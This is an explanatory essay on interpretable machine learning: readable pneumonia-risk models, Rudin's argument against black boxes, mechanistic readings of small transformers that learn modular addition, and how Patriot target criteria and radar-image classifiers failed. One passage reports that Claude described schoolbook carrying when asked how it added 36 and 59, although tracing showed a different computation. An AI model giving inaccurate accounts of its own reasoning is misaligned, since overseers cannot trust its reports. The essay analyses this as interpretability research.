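log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is now one patient's probability of death. Each f can take any shape that fits the data, and a doctor can view it as a graph. Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues built these curves from many small trees, each using a single feature. They then added 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, such as age with cancer, each shown as a heat map, for a total of 56 terms.

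If asthma were the only feature, the invented numbers would give log-odds of −2.09 without asthma and −2.94 with it, so the asthma term would be −0.85. A doctor who distrusts this term can set it to zero, which raises an asthmatic's predicted risk from 5 to 11 per cent, the same as everyone else's. Setting it to +0.7 raises the risk to 20 per cent. The real model also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and a doctor could delete or redraw its asthma graph in the same way.

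A doctor has to estimate the corrected value, however, because the data include no asthmatics treated at home. The edited model would probably also score slightly worse on the test patients, since the asthmatics among them did have a lower risk of death.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
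| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs beat the random forest by 0.012 on pneumonia. On readmission, it practically tied with the boosted trees, a series of small trees each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. The comparison doesn't include the 1990s neural network, but AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, describes the new model as equally accurate.

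The graphs also revealed problems the original team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero, so no patient had a recorded rate in that range.

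Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the graphs as causal. The model spreads effects across related features, so adding or removing one and retraining can change the graphs of the others. If someone removed asthma and retrained, the model might attribute part of the same misleading reduction in risk to wheezing.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and readability when the features are meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Rudin's team gained much more by reading the results and correcting the errors they found in the data. In the asthma case, reading the model also revealed a problem to correct, but the correction made the model safer for a new use, an improvement the test score could not measure.

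The alternative is to keep the black box and fit a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong for some inputs, since otherwise it could replace the original. The explanation may also use different features from the original. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can approximate one that doesn't.

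COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake. A three-rule CORELS list that uses only age, sex and number of past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

A finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that if this set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes one simple enough to read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops the argument formally, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) summarises the proof. The proof assumes that every good complex model has a simpler model within some distance δ of it. If we choose as many good complex models as possible that are at least 2δ apart,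 the balls of radius δ around them do not overlap. Each ball contains a simple model, so there are at least as many good simple models as balls.

The pneumonia study is a good example of this. Its models had similar error rates, although one used 10 parameters and the network used about 600. They also made mistakes about different patients. When five of the models each selected the 40 per cent of patients with the lowest predicted risk, 53 of the patients selected by at least one model had died, but only 7 of those 53 had been selected by all five. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives a similar example from credit scoring. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scores at Fair Isaac, found that every model with between 27 and 36 features performed equally well on the test data.

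The argument is weakest in assuming that a simple model lies close to every good complex one, which is much less plausible for X-rays than for 46 clinical features. *Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) replies to Rudin that some of the most important medical uses of machine learning involve images and other complex data. Rudin points to networks that classify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, and that were nearly as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. A person can see which parts matched, but the network still learns for itself what counts as similar.

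Another reply is that explanations work well enough. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites user studies in which people found a neural network explainable when it came with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the features. The paper adds that the mere presence of an explanation, even a false one, can persuade people, so their approval is weak evidence that explanations work.

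*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests explanations better by turning them into predictors. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, an additive model 0.900 and the predictor built from SHAP 0.895. The paper concludes that its results tend to count against Rudin's position, because a user can keep the more accurate black box and still learn nearly as much from its explanations. But the additive model used splines, a type of smooth curve, which Caruana and colleagues found less accurate on the pneumonia data than curves built from trees. That choice may explain some of the 0.017 gap between the black box and the additive model.

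SHAP might well have exposed the asthma problem in the 1990s network. Correcting it would have been harder, because a network has no separate asthma term to delete.

Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The effect of either rule would depend on how large the accuracy gap is between black boxes and readable models.

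### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

For years, boosted trees were the leading models for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns like the pneumonia records. The main new alternatives are tabular foundation models, large networks trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. The best known, TabPFN, takes a table of past cases with known outcomes and predicts the outcomes of new cases without further training. *TabPFN* (2025) quotes the developers' claim that the model beat all earlier methods "by a wide margin" on datasets of up to 10,000 samples.

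Later comparisons mostly found a smaller advantage. *TabTune* (2025) reports average accuracies of about 0.85 to 0.88 for foundation models and 0.83 to 0.86 for boosted trees. It adds that boosted trees may still be preferable for large datasets. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 over 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a broader benchmark, TabArena, on which the newer TabPFN-2.5 substantially outperformed tuned tree models.

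Medical data give a more mixed picture. These scores come from *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026):

| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill patients) | 0.981 | 0.979 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.759 |

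TabPFN-3's three leads are all smaller than the margins of variation reported for XGBoost. Its deficits on the two intensive-care datasets are well above those margins, so the evidence that it is worse there is stronger than the evidence that it is better elsewhere.

Readable models have improved too. The Explainable Boosting Machine is an additive model of the same family as the 2015 pneumonia model, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as competitive with XGBoost and random forests on standard datasets. The studies use different data, so it would be risky to combine their results to calculate how far the Explainable Boosting Machine trails TabPFN. A gap of two or three points on small tables seems a reasonable guess, which is about what the pneumonia team gave up when it rejected its neural network.

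The foundation models are also hard to interpret. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds some recognisable structure in TabPFN's internal activations, but notes that researchers still understand very little about how such models compute their predictions.

### How readable is a readable model?

The rule learner that exposed the asthma problem produced sets of between 90 and 427 rules in the 1997 study. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the side with the higher total. A doctor could find the asthma rule and delete it, but would need to look at all the rules that applied to a particular patient to understand that patient's prediction. The additive model for hospital readmission had more than 4,000 terms. To make it manageable, Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by their effect on one patient at a time,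 which helps to explain a prediction but makes it easier to miss an error that affects other people.

Complexity theory offers a more exact way to compare models. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines how hard it is for a computer to answer particular questions about a model with yes-or-no features. One question is how few features would have to change to reverse the output. This is easy to answer for a linear model, by changing features in order of how far each moves the score towards the other answer until the output reverses. It is also easy for a decision diagram, which is like a tree whose branches can rejoin, but it is NP-complete for a neural network.

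Whether linear models or decision diagrams are easier to explain depends on the question, but networks are never the easiest. A doctor might want the smallest set of features that settles the output whatever the values of the rest. Finding it remains easy for linear models, but is NP-complete for decision diagrams and thought to be harder still for networks. Counting how many combinations of the unknown features lead to a given output is easy for decision diagrams but hard for both linear models and networks. These, too, are worst-case results.

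Even a single path through a decision tree can mislead. Suppose a tree first checks whether the patient has cancer, and predicts high risk if so. If not, it checks whether blood pressure is very low, and predicts high risk if it is and low risk if it isn't. For a patient with very low blood pressure and no cancer, the path is "no cancer and very low blood pressure, therefore high risk". But very low blood pressure alone is enough, since the tree would also predict high risk if the patient had cancer. A doctor reading the path might wrongly think that the absence of cancer contributed to the risk.

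The problem gets worse as the tree grows. If a tree checks twenty conditions in turn, any one of which means high risk, the longest path to "high risk" includes nineteen irrelevant negatives before the one positive condition. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, conclude that explanations read directly from trees can contain any number of unnecessary conditions, and they extend the criticism to rule lists and unordered sets of rules. They still see good reason to use these models, because software can usually remove the unnecessary conditions quickly and leave a shorter rule that is guaranteed to hold.

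## A small network that learned modular addition, and how its rule was read

Nobody could tell what else the pneumonia network had learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer that kind of question by working out, from a trained network's weights and activations (the outputs of its units), what the network computes. One of their most complete results is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studies a network trained only to add two numbers modulo 113. This means adding them and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

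The inputs run from 0 to 112, giving 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them and kept the rest for testing. The network is a small transformer, the type behind today's language models, with about 227,000 weights. It receives its inputs as 113 arbitrary symbols, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4, and looks up a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each input. A step called attention then combines information from the two inputs, 512 ReLU units process the result, and a last layer scores each of the 113 possible answers. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

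### Addition by rotation

The rule the researchers found in the weights places the numbers around a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, and w = 2πk/113, the embedding turns the input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. Each time a grows by 1, the point moves k/113 of a full turn. After 113 steps it has made exactly k turns and is back where it started, so the rule needs no separate step to subtract 113.

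To add a and b, the network needs the point for a + b, whose angle is the sum of the two angles. Two identities from school trigonometry give its coordinates as products of values the network already has:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Attention is a natural place to compute products, because it multiplies the inputs' embeddings by attention weights that themselves depend on the inputs. Two of the network's four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) do this, and the ReLU units do the rest. The last layer then compares the point for a + b with the point for each candidate answer c:

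cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them as weights and only has to compute a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For example, 100 + 20 is 120, which is 7 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the point for 100 lies at 140.2° and the point for 20 at 172.0°.

- Coordinates for 100: −0.7680 and 0.6404
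- Coordinates for 20: −0.9904 and 0.1386
- cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.7680)(−0.9904) − (0.6404)(0.1386) = 0.672
- sin(w(a + b)) = (0.6404)(−0.9904) + (−0.7680)(0.1386) = −0.741

The point for 7 lies at 312.2°, and its coordinates are also 0.672 and −0.741. Its score is 0.672² + 0.741², which is 1.

One frequency is not enough, though. Eight steps at frequency 14 come to 112/113 of a turn, so numbers that are eight apart lie almost on top of each other, and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up the scores:

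| Frequency | Answer 7 (correct) | Answer 8 | Answer 15 | Answer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Only the right answer gets the full score at every frequency. (The table counts the frequencies equally, whereas the trained network gives some of them more weight than others.)

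### Checking the reading

The activations repeated in regular waves as the inputs changed, which gave the researchers their first clue. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding, and the later layers used five of those. A sum of five cosines, as in the table, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

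A formula can fit the network's scores even if the network computes them another way, so the researchers also did ablations, in which they removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 ReLU units with simple trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change.

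The last layer should need only ten quantities from the ReLU units, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers removed those ten and left everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

### How the rule formed

After about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised the training pairs but still did badly on the pairs held out for testing. Its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". The change looks sudden if one watches only the test results.

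Since Nanda and colleagues knew the finished rule, they could look for traces of it in earlier versions of the network. They used two measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the scores, and so measures how well the trigonometric rule would do by itself. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures how well the network does on the training pairs without them. The two measures divide the training into three stages:

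1. **Memorisation (up to pass 1,400):** excluded loss falls together with the ordinary training loss, so the network is learning the training pairs without the key frequencies.
2. **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400):** excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stay flat. The network comes to depend on the trigonometric rule even for pairs it has already memorised, but the memorised part still disrupts its answers to new pairs.
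3. **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000):** the memorised part disappears and the test loss drops sharply.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, seems to drive the shift from memorising to the rule. Here it shrinks each weight by 0.1 per cent per step, so a weight halves about every 693 steps unless fitting the data counteracts this. Memorising some 3,800 separate answers takes larger weights than the trigonometric rule does, so once the network can answer the training pairs either way, weight decay favours the rule. Without weight decay or some similar constraint, the networks did not grok at all. With enough training data, the test loss fell at the same time as the training loss.

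*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, cites later work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. That theory predicted that a network could also go from perfect test results back to poor ones, and experiments confirmed it. According to the survey, researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely for grokking, but they typically derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions of the network. The measures are therefore better at explaining a past training run than at giving warning during a new one. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

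### The same data, a different rule

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks in the same way, from different random starting weights. All four learned to add by rotation, but each used its own set of three or four frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Nothing about addition favours one set over the other. This is another example of the Rashomon effect, here among networks that all give the right answers.

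Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported a bigger difference. They called the method described above the "clock" and found another, the "pizza", in transformers whose attention always gives both inputs equal weight. Such attention can't multiply the inputs together, but it can average them. The average of two points on the circle is the point halfway between them:

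½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is. The angle of the line is half the angle for a + b. The ReLU units double it, and they can do so because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for answer c is then

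|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor at the front is a weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The networks in this study added modulo 59, which is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs produce weak scores. One pizza network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right with only one circle left in place, and 91.4 per cent with three. For each of those circles alone, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

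Neither study explained how the ReLU units did their part. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for pizza networks. Each unit adds its own angle φ to the incoming wave, and its output weights carry an angle of 2φ. The values of φ are spread almost evenly around the circle. Adding up the units is therefore like estimating the area under a curve by slicing it into thin rectangles, and the exact area, with φ running over a full turn, is

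∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the score the network needs. The explanation also held for another 150 networks. Yip and colleagues noticed that the scores of supposed pizza networks were closer to the clock formula than they should have been. The networks were using extra frequencies, double the main ones, to make up for the nearly opposite pairs.

The clock and the pizza may even be the same algorithm. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks by looking at all the units of one frequency together. They also downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that its ReLU units received the same disc of halfway points as a pizza network's. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in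 practice. If they are right, part of the account of how networks compute the final scores was wrong. The formula for those scores would still hold, since the ablations support it directly, but a formula can fit a network's outputs very well without showing how the network computes them.

Many of the networks lack such an explanation. Zhong and colleagues successfully trained a set of one-layer transformers, and by a strict test only 34 per cent of them arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

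### Two readings of one network

A related dispute concerns networks that combine shuffles. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as one of those 120. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the equivalent single shuffle.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. It then scores each candidate answer by the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Modular addition is the special case in which every matrix is a rotation. The trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2cos θ, so the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock score. The matrix explanation accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the main network's scores.

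Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. They concluded that units check simple facts, such as whether the combined shuffle puts a particular object in a particular place. When it does, the unit's two inputs sum to zero. Five objects give 25 such facts, which together identify any of the 120 shuffles. A ReLU unit detects a zero sum imperfectly because it also outputs zero for negative sums, so Stander and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which is zero only when the inputs cancel. The loss went down, which the matrix reading does not predict.

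Both teams had supported their readings with ablations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both had described the individual units correctly but neither had explained precisely how the units work together. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' tests on a network for which that team's reading could not be true, and the results still supported it. A reading that passes such tests may therefore still be wrong, so Wu and colleagues turned to mathematical proof as a stricter standard.

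### From a reading to a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed that people who understand a network should be able to prove how accurate it is with less work than trying every input. They tested the idea on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The task has 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all.

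The networks work by paying more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copying whichever number gets the most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues could therefore prove that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers, and that the results carry over to all the others. They made further simplifications to shorten the proof, some of which appear here:

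| What the proof does | Operations (approx.) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Checks sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treats the smaller numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also uses a rough, cheap approximation of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

Going from the first row to the second cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The guarantee weakens quickly in later rows. The networks are the same in every row and their true accuracy is 99.9 per cent, so the shortfall comes entirely from the limits of the proofs.

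The shortfall comes from small errors left unexplained by the reading. A proof has to allow for these combining in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel out. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They see this as a key obstacle, and it is likely to grow with the number of layers.

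Wu and colleagues applied the method to the shuffling networks. The table of scores for 100 + 20 can illustrate their proof. Under the formula, the right answer, 7, scores 2.41 higher than 23. If someone can prove that the real network's scores for these two answers differ from the formula's by less than 2.41 in total, then 23 cannot outscore 7. A program repeats the comparison for every wrong answer and every pair of inputs, and counts the pairs for which the right answer is certain to score highest.

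Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine shuffles of five objects. Using their reading, which draws on both earlier ones, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. They could prove no such guarantee for any network using the reading by Stander and colleagues, but this doesn't refute that reading, since a cleverer proof might do better. For roughly half of the networks, the new reading gave no guarantee either. When Wu and colleagues inspected these, they found that many did not work as the new reading described, which the ablations had not revealed.

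A compact proof requires someone to understand the network first, but a solver-based proof does not. Both require an exact definition of the correct output. Such a definition exists for addition and shuffling, but not for detecting a person beside a railway line.

### Reading language models

Language models also learn to add, although they aren't trained only for that. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the total, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Claude's training text contains many descriptions of that method, so its reply is poor evidence of what it computed.

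The tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and in those cases it captured only part of the computation. This shows that people can read much less of a large model than of the addition network, although the quarter isn't directly comparable with the addition network's 95 per cent, which is a share of the variation in the scores over every possible input.

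According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), more recent work by Feucht and colleagues showed that the open model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition circuit for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The paper argues that this is a reason to trust the model on new sums, provided that it keeps using the circuit and the circuit keeps controlling its answers. In a safety argument, these conditions are the difficult part to establish, because someone can know how a circuit works without knowing when the model will use it.

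Reading a network's rule also requires knowing what kind of pattern to look for. Waves are a natural way to describe modular addition, so Nanda and colleagues had a good place to start. When other researchers trained transformers to multiply modulo a prime, the networks seemed to use every frequency, with no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the structure appears once each number is relabelled as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Their product is 3⁵, which is 5, so multiplying the numbers means adding the exponents, and the network can do that on a circle. Mathematicians have known this relabelling for centuries, but for most of what a language model does, nobody has a comparable theory to suggest the right one.

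Another approach is to train models that are easier to read. In an ordinary network, a single weight can be part of many circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes transformers trained with most of their weights forced to be zero. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing only the few units in a circuit made performance on its task collapse. The circuits could be made as accurate as desired, but only by including more connections.

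*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. As with Rudin's readable models, this does not explain the models people already use, which are not sparse. OpenAI's researchers have tried to address this by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. A circuit found in the sparse model might then help explain the ordinary one, to the extent that the translation is accurate.

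## Written criteria and trained networks for recognising military targets

Researchers had to analyse the addition network's weights to find its rule. But the Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, recognised enemy missiles by criteria that engineers had written, so anyone with access to the criteria could read them. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait met those criteria, and a Patriot crew shot it down, killing both people on board.

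### How a Tornado matched the description of a missile

A Patriot battery's radar records the successive positions of each object in the sky as a track. The software compares the speed, altitude and flight path from this track with stored criteria for each type of threat, such as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the criteria for these missiles covered the flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal.

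The ministry did not publish the thresholds, but an invented rule can show how such criteria work. Suppose the software labels a track as an anti-radiation missile if all of these are true:

- its speed is between 200 and 1,200 m/s
- it is losing height
- it is heading within 10° of the battery
- it has sent no identification reply

A jet descending towards an airfield at 220 m/s on a course that passes over the battery meets the first three conditions. Only the identification reply distinguishes it from a missile.

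The inquiry called the real criteria "very broad", because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. Each missile added to the list can widen the ranges. If the invented rule had to cover only a missile that dives at more than 600 m/s, its lower limit could be 600 m/s, which is faster than any jet approaches an airfield. Adding one slow missile would lower the limit to 200 m/s. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

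The Tornado was at 17,938 feet (about 5.5 km) and had just begun its descent, so its flight profile now met the criteria. The crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

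The identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a signal that an aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. The Tornado's equipment did not answer, and the inquiry concluded that it had a fault, most likely in the power supply. It also found that the cockpit might not warn the crew of some power failures. The missile battery could send the encrypted form of the signal, but it lacked the codes for an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The rule counted a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, although a friendly aircraft with broken equipment also fails to reply.

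The battery was also still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The software had applied its criteria correctly, and the crew had followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry could find the fault by reading the criteria, but someone could have found it the same way earlier. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to its base. Comparing these with the missile criteria would have shown that a returning aircraft could meet the criteria if its IFF failed.

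### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

In April 2003, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The pilot, whom The Register (2004) named as Nathan White, died. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another US fighter and its pilot responded by bombing the radar.

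The Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish exactly why such incidents happened, but it identified three general weaknesses. The encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust the software.

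That procedure suited a heavy missile attack, in which people would have no time to consider each target. In Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. With about 60 Patriot units in the area, units could have observed friendly aircraft some 2.5 million times. A rule that misclassified one observation in a million could therefore be expected to make two or three mistakes.

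The same imbalance affects how much an operator should trust an alarm. Suppose the software detects all nine missiles but raises a false alarm on one friendly flight in 4,000. It would produce about ten false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control, which required changes to the software, displays and training.

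### Recognising vehicles in radar images

The Patriot's criteria used a few numbers computed from a track, but telling a tank from a truck usually requires an image. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes one by combining the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path, and it works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the beam can't reach. Echoes from the surrounding ground are called clutter.

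Many early programs for recognising vehicles in these images matched templates (Masarik, 2022). The program stores reference images of each vehicle from many directions, compares a new image with all of them and chooses the vehicle with the best match. With one template for every 10° of rotation, ten vehicles need 360 templates. A person can compare the best-matching template with the new image and judge whether the match makes sense. Clutter was already a concern for this method, and Kaplan, Murenzi and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of signal-to-clutter ratio on template-based ATR*, tested ways of transforming the images to bring out the vehicle and suppress the ground around it.

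MSTAR is a public dataset of radar images that US military research agencies collected in the 1990s. It covers ten types of military vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a bulldozer and a truck. In the standard test, researchers train a program on images taken with the radar looking down at 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used 3,671 MSTAR images for training and 3,203 for testing. A modern deep network correctly identified 99.1 per cent of the test images.

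However, the training and test images are very similar. Most of the public images come from a single location, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), and the ground around each type of vehicle looks much the same in both sets. As Shaya recounts, Schumacher and Rosenbach showed in 2004 that several recognition methods got high scores by exploiting this shared clutter, and they cautioned against expecting similar results in real conditions. This was years before deep networks became popular in the field, so the problem doesn't depend on deep learning.

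### Why training prefers the background

The ground around a vehicle in MSTAR is a shortcut, like asthma in the pneumonia records. Researchers call a model's tendency to learn to rely on such cues shortcut learning. A small example shows why a model can learn to rely on the background more than the vehicle, even when the vehicle itself is a good cue.

Suppose a model must distinguish tanks from trucks using 1,000 images. The vehicle cue is +1 if the object looks like a tank and −1 if it looks like a truck. It is right in 950 images and wrong in 50, perhaps because something partly hides the vehicle. The background cue is +1 for the field where the tanks stood and −1 for the field where the trucks stood, so it is right in all 1,000. The model computes

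score = w₁ × vehicle cue + w₂ × background cue

and answers "tank" if the score is positive. Both weights start at zero.

With a standard loss, each image initially contributes +0.5 to a cue's weight update if the cue is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. The average contribution is 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45 for the vehicle cue and 0.50 for the background cue. With a step size of 1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.50 after the first step and 0.69 and 0.79 after the second. The background weight stays larger because the background cue is right in all 50 training images where the two cues disagree.

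When the cues disagree, the model follows the background. It classifies every training image correctly, and would do equally well on test images from the same two fields. In a new place where tanks and trucks stand on the same ground, the background does not help to distinguish them, so the model is right only half the time. The vehicle cue alone would have been right in 95 per cent of cases.

### How much credit belongs to the clutter

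Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, blacked out parts of the test images to find out what a network trained on MSTAR depended on. The network classified 98 per cent of the images correctly when they were complete, 27 per cent with the vehicle hidden, and 33 per cent with only the clutter hidden. The results varied widely between vehicles. For the BTR-70, a personnel carrier, accuracy was 70 per cent when only clutter was visible and 6 per cent when only the vehicle was visible. For the ZSU, an anti-aircraft vehicle, the figures were 4 and 99 per cent.

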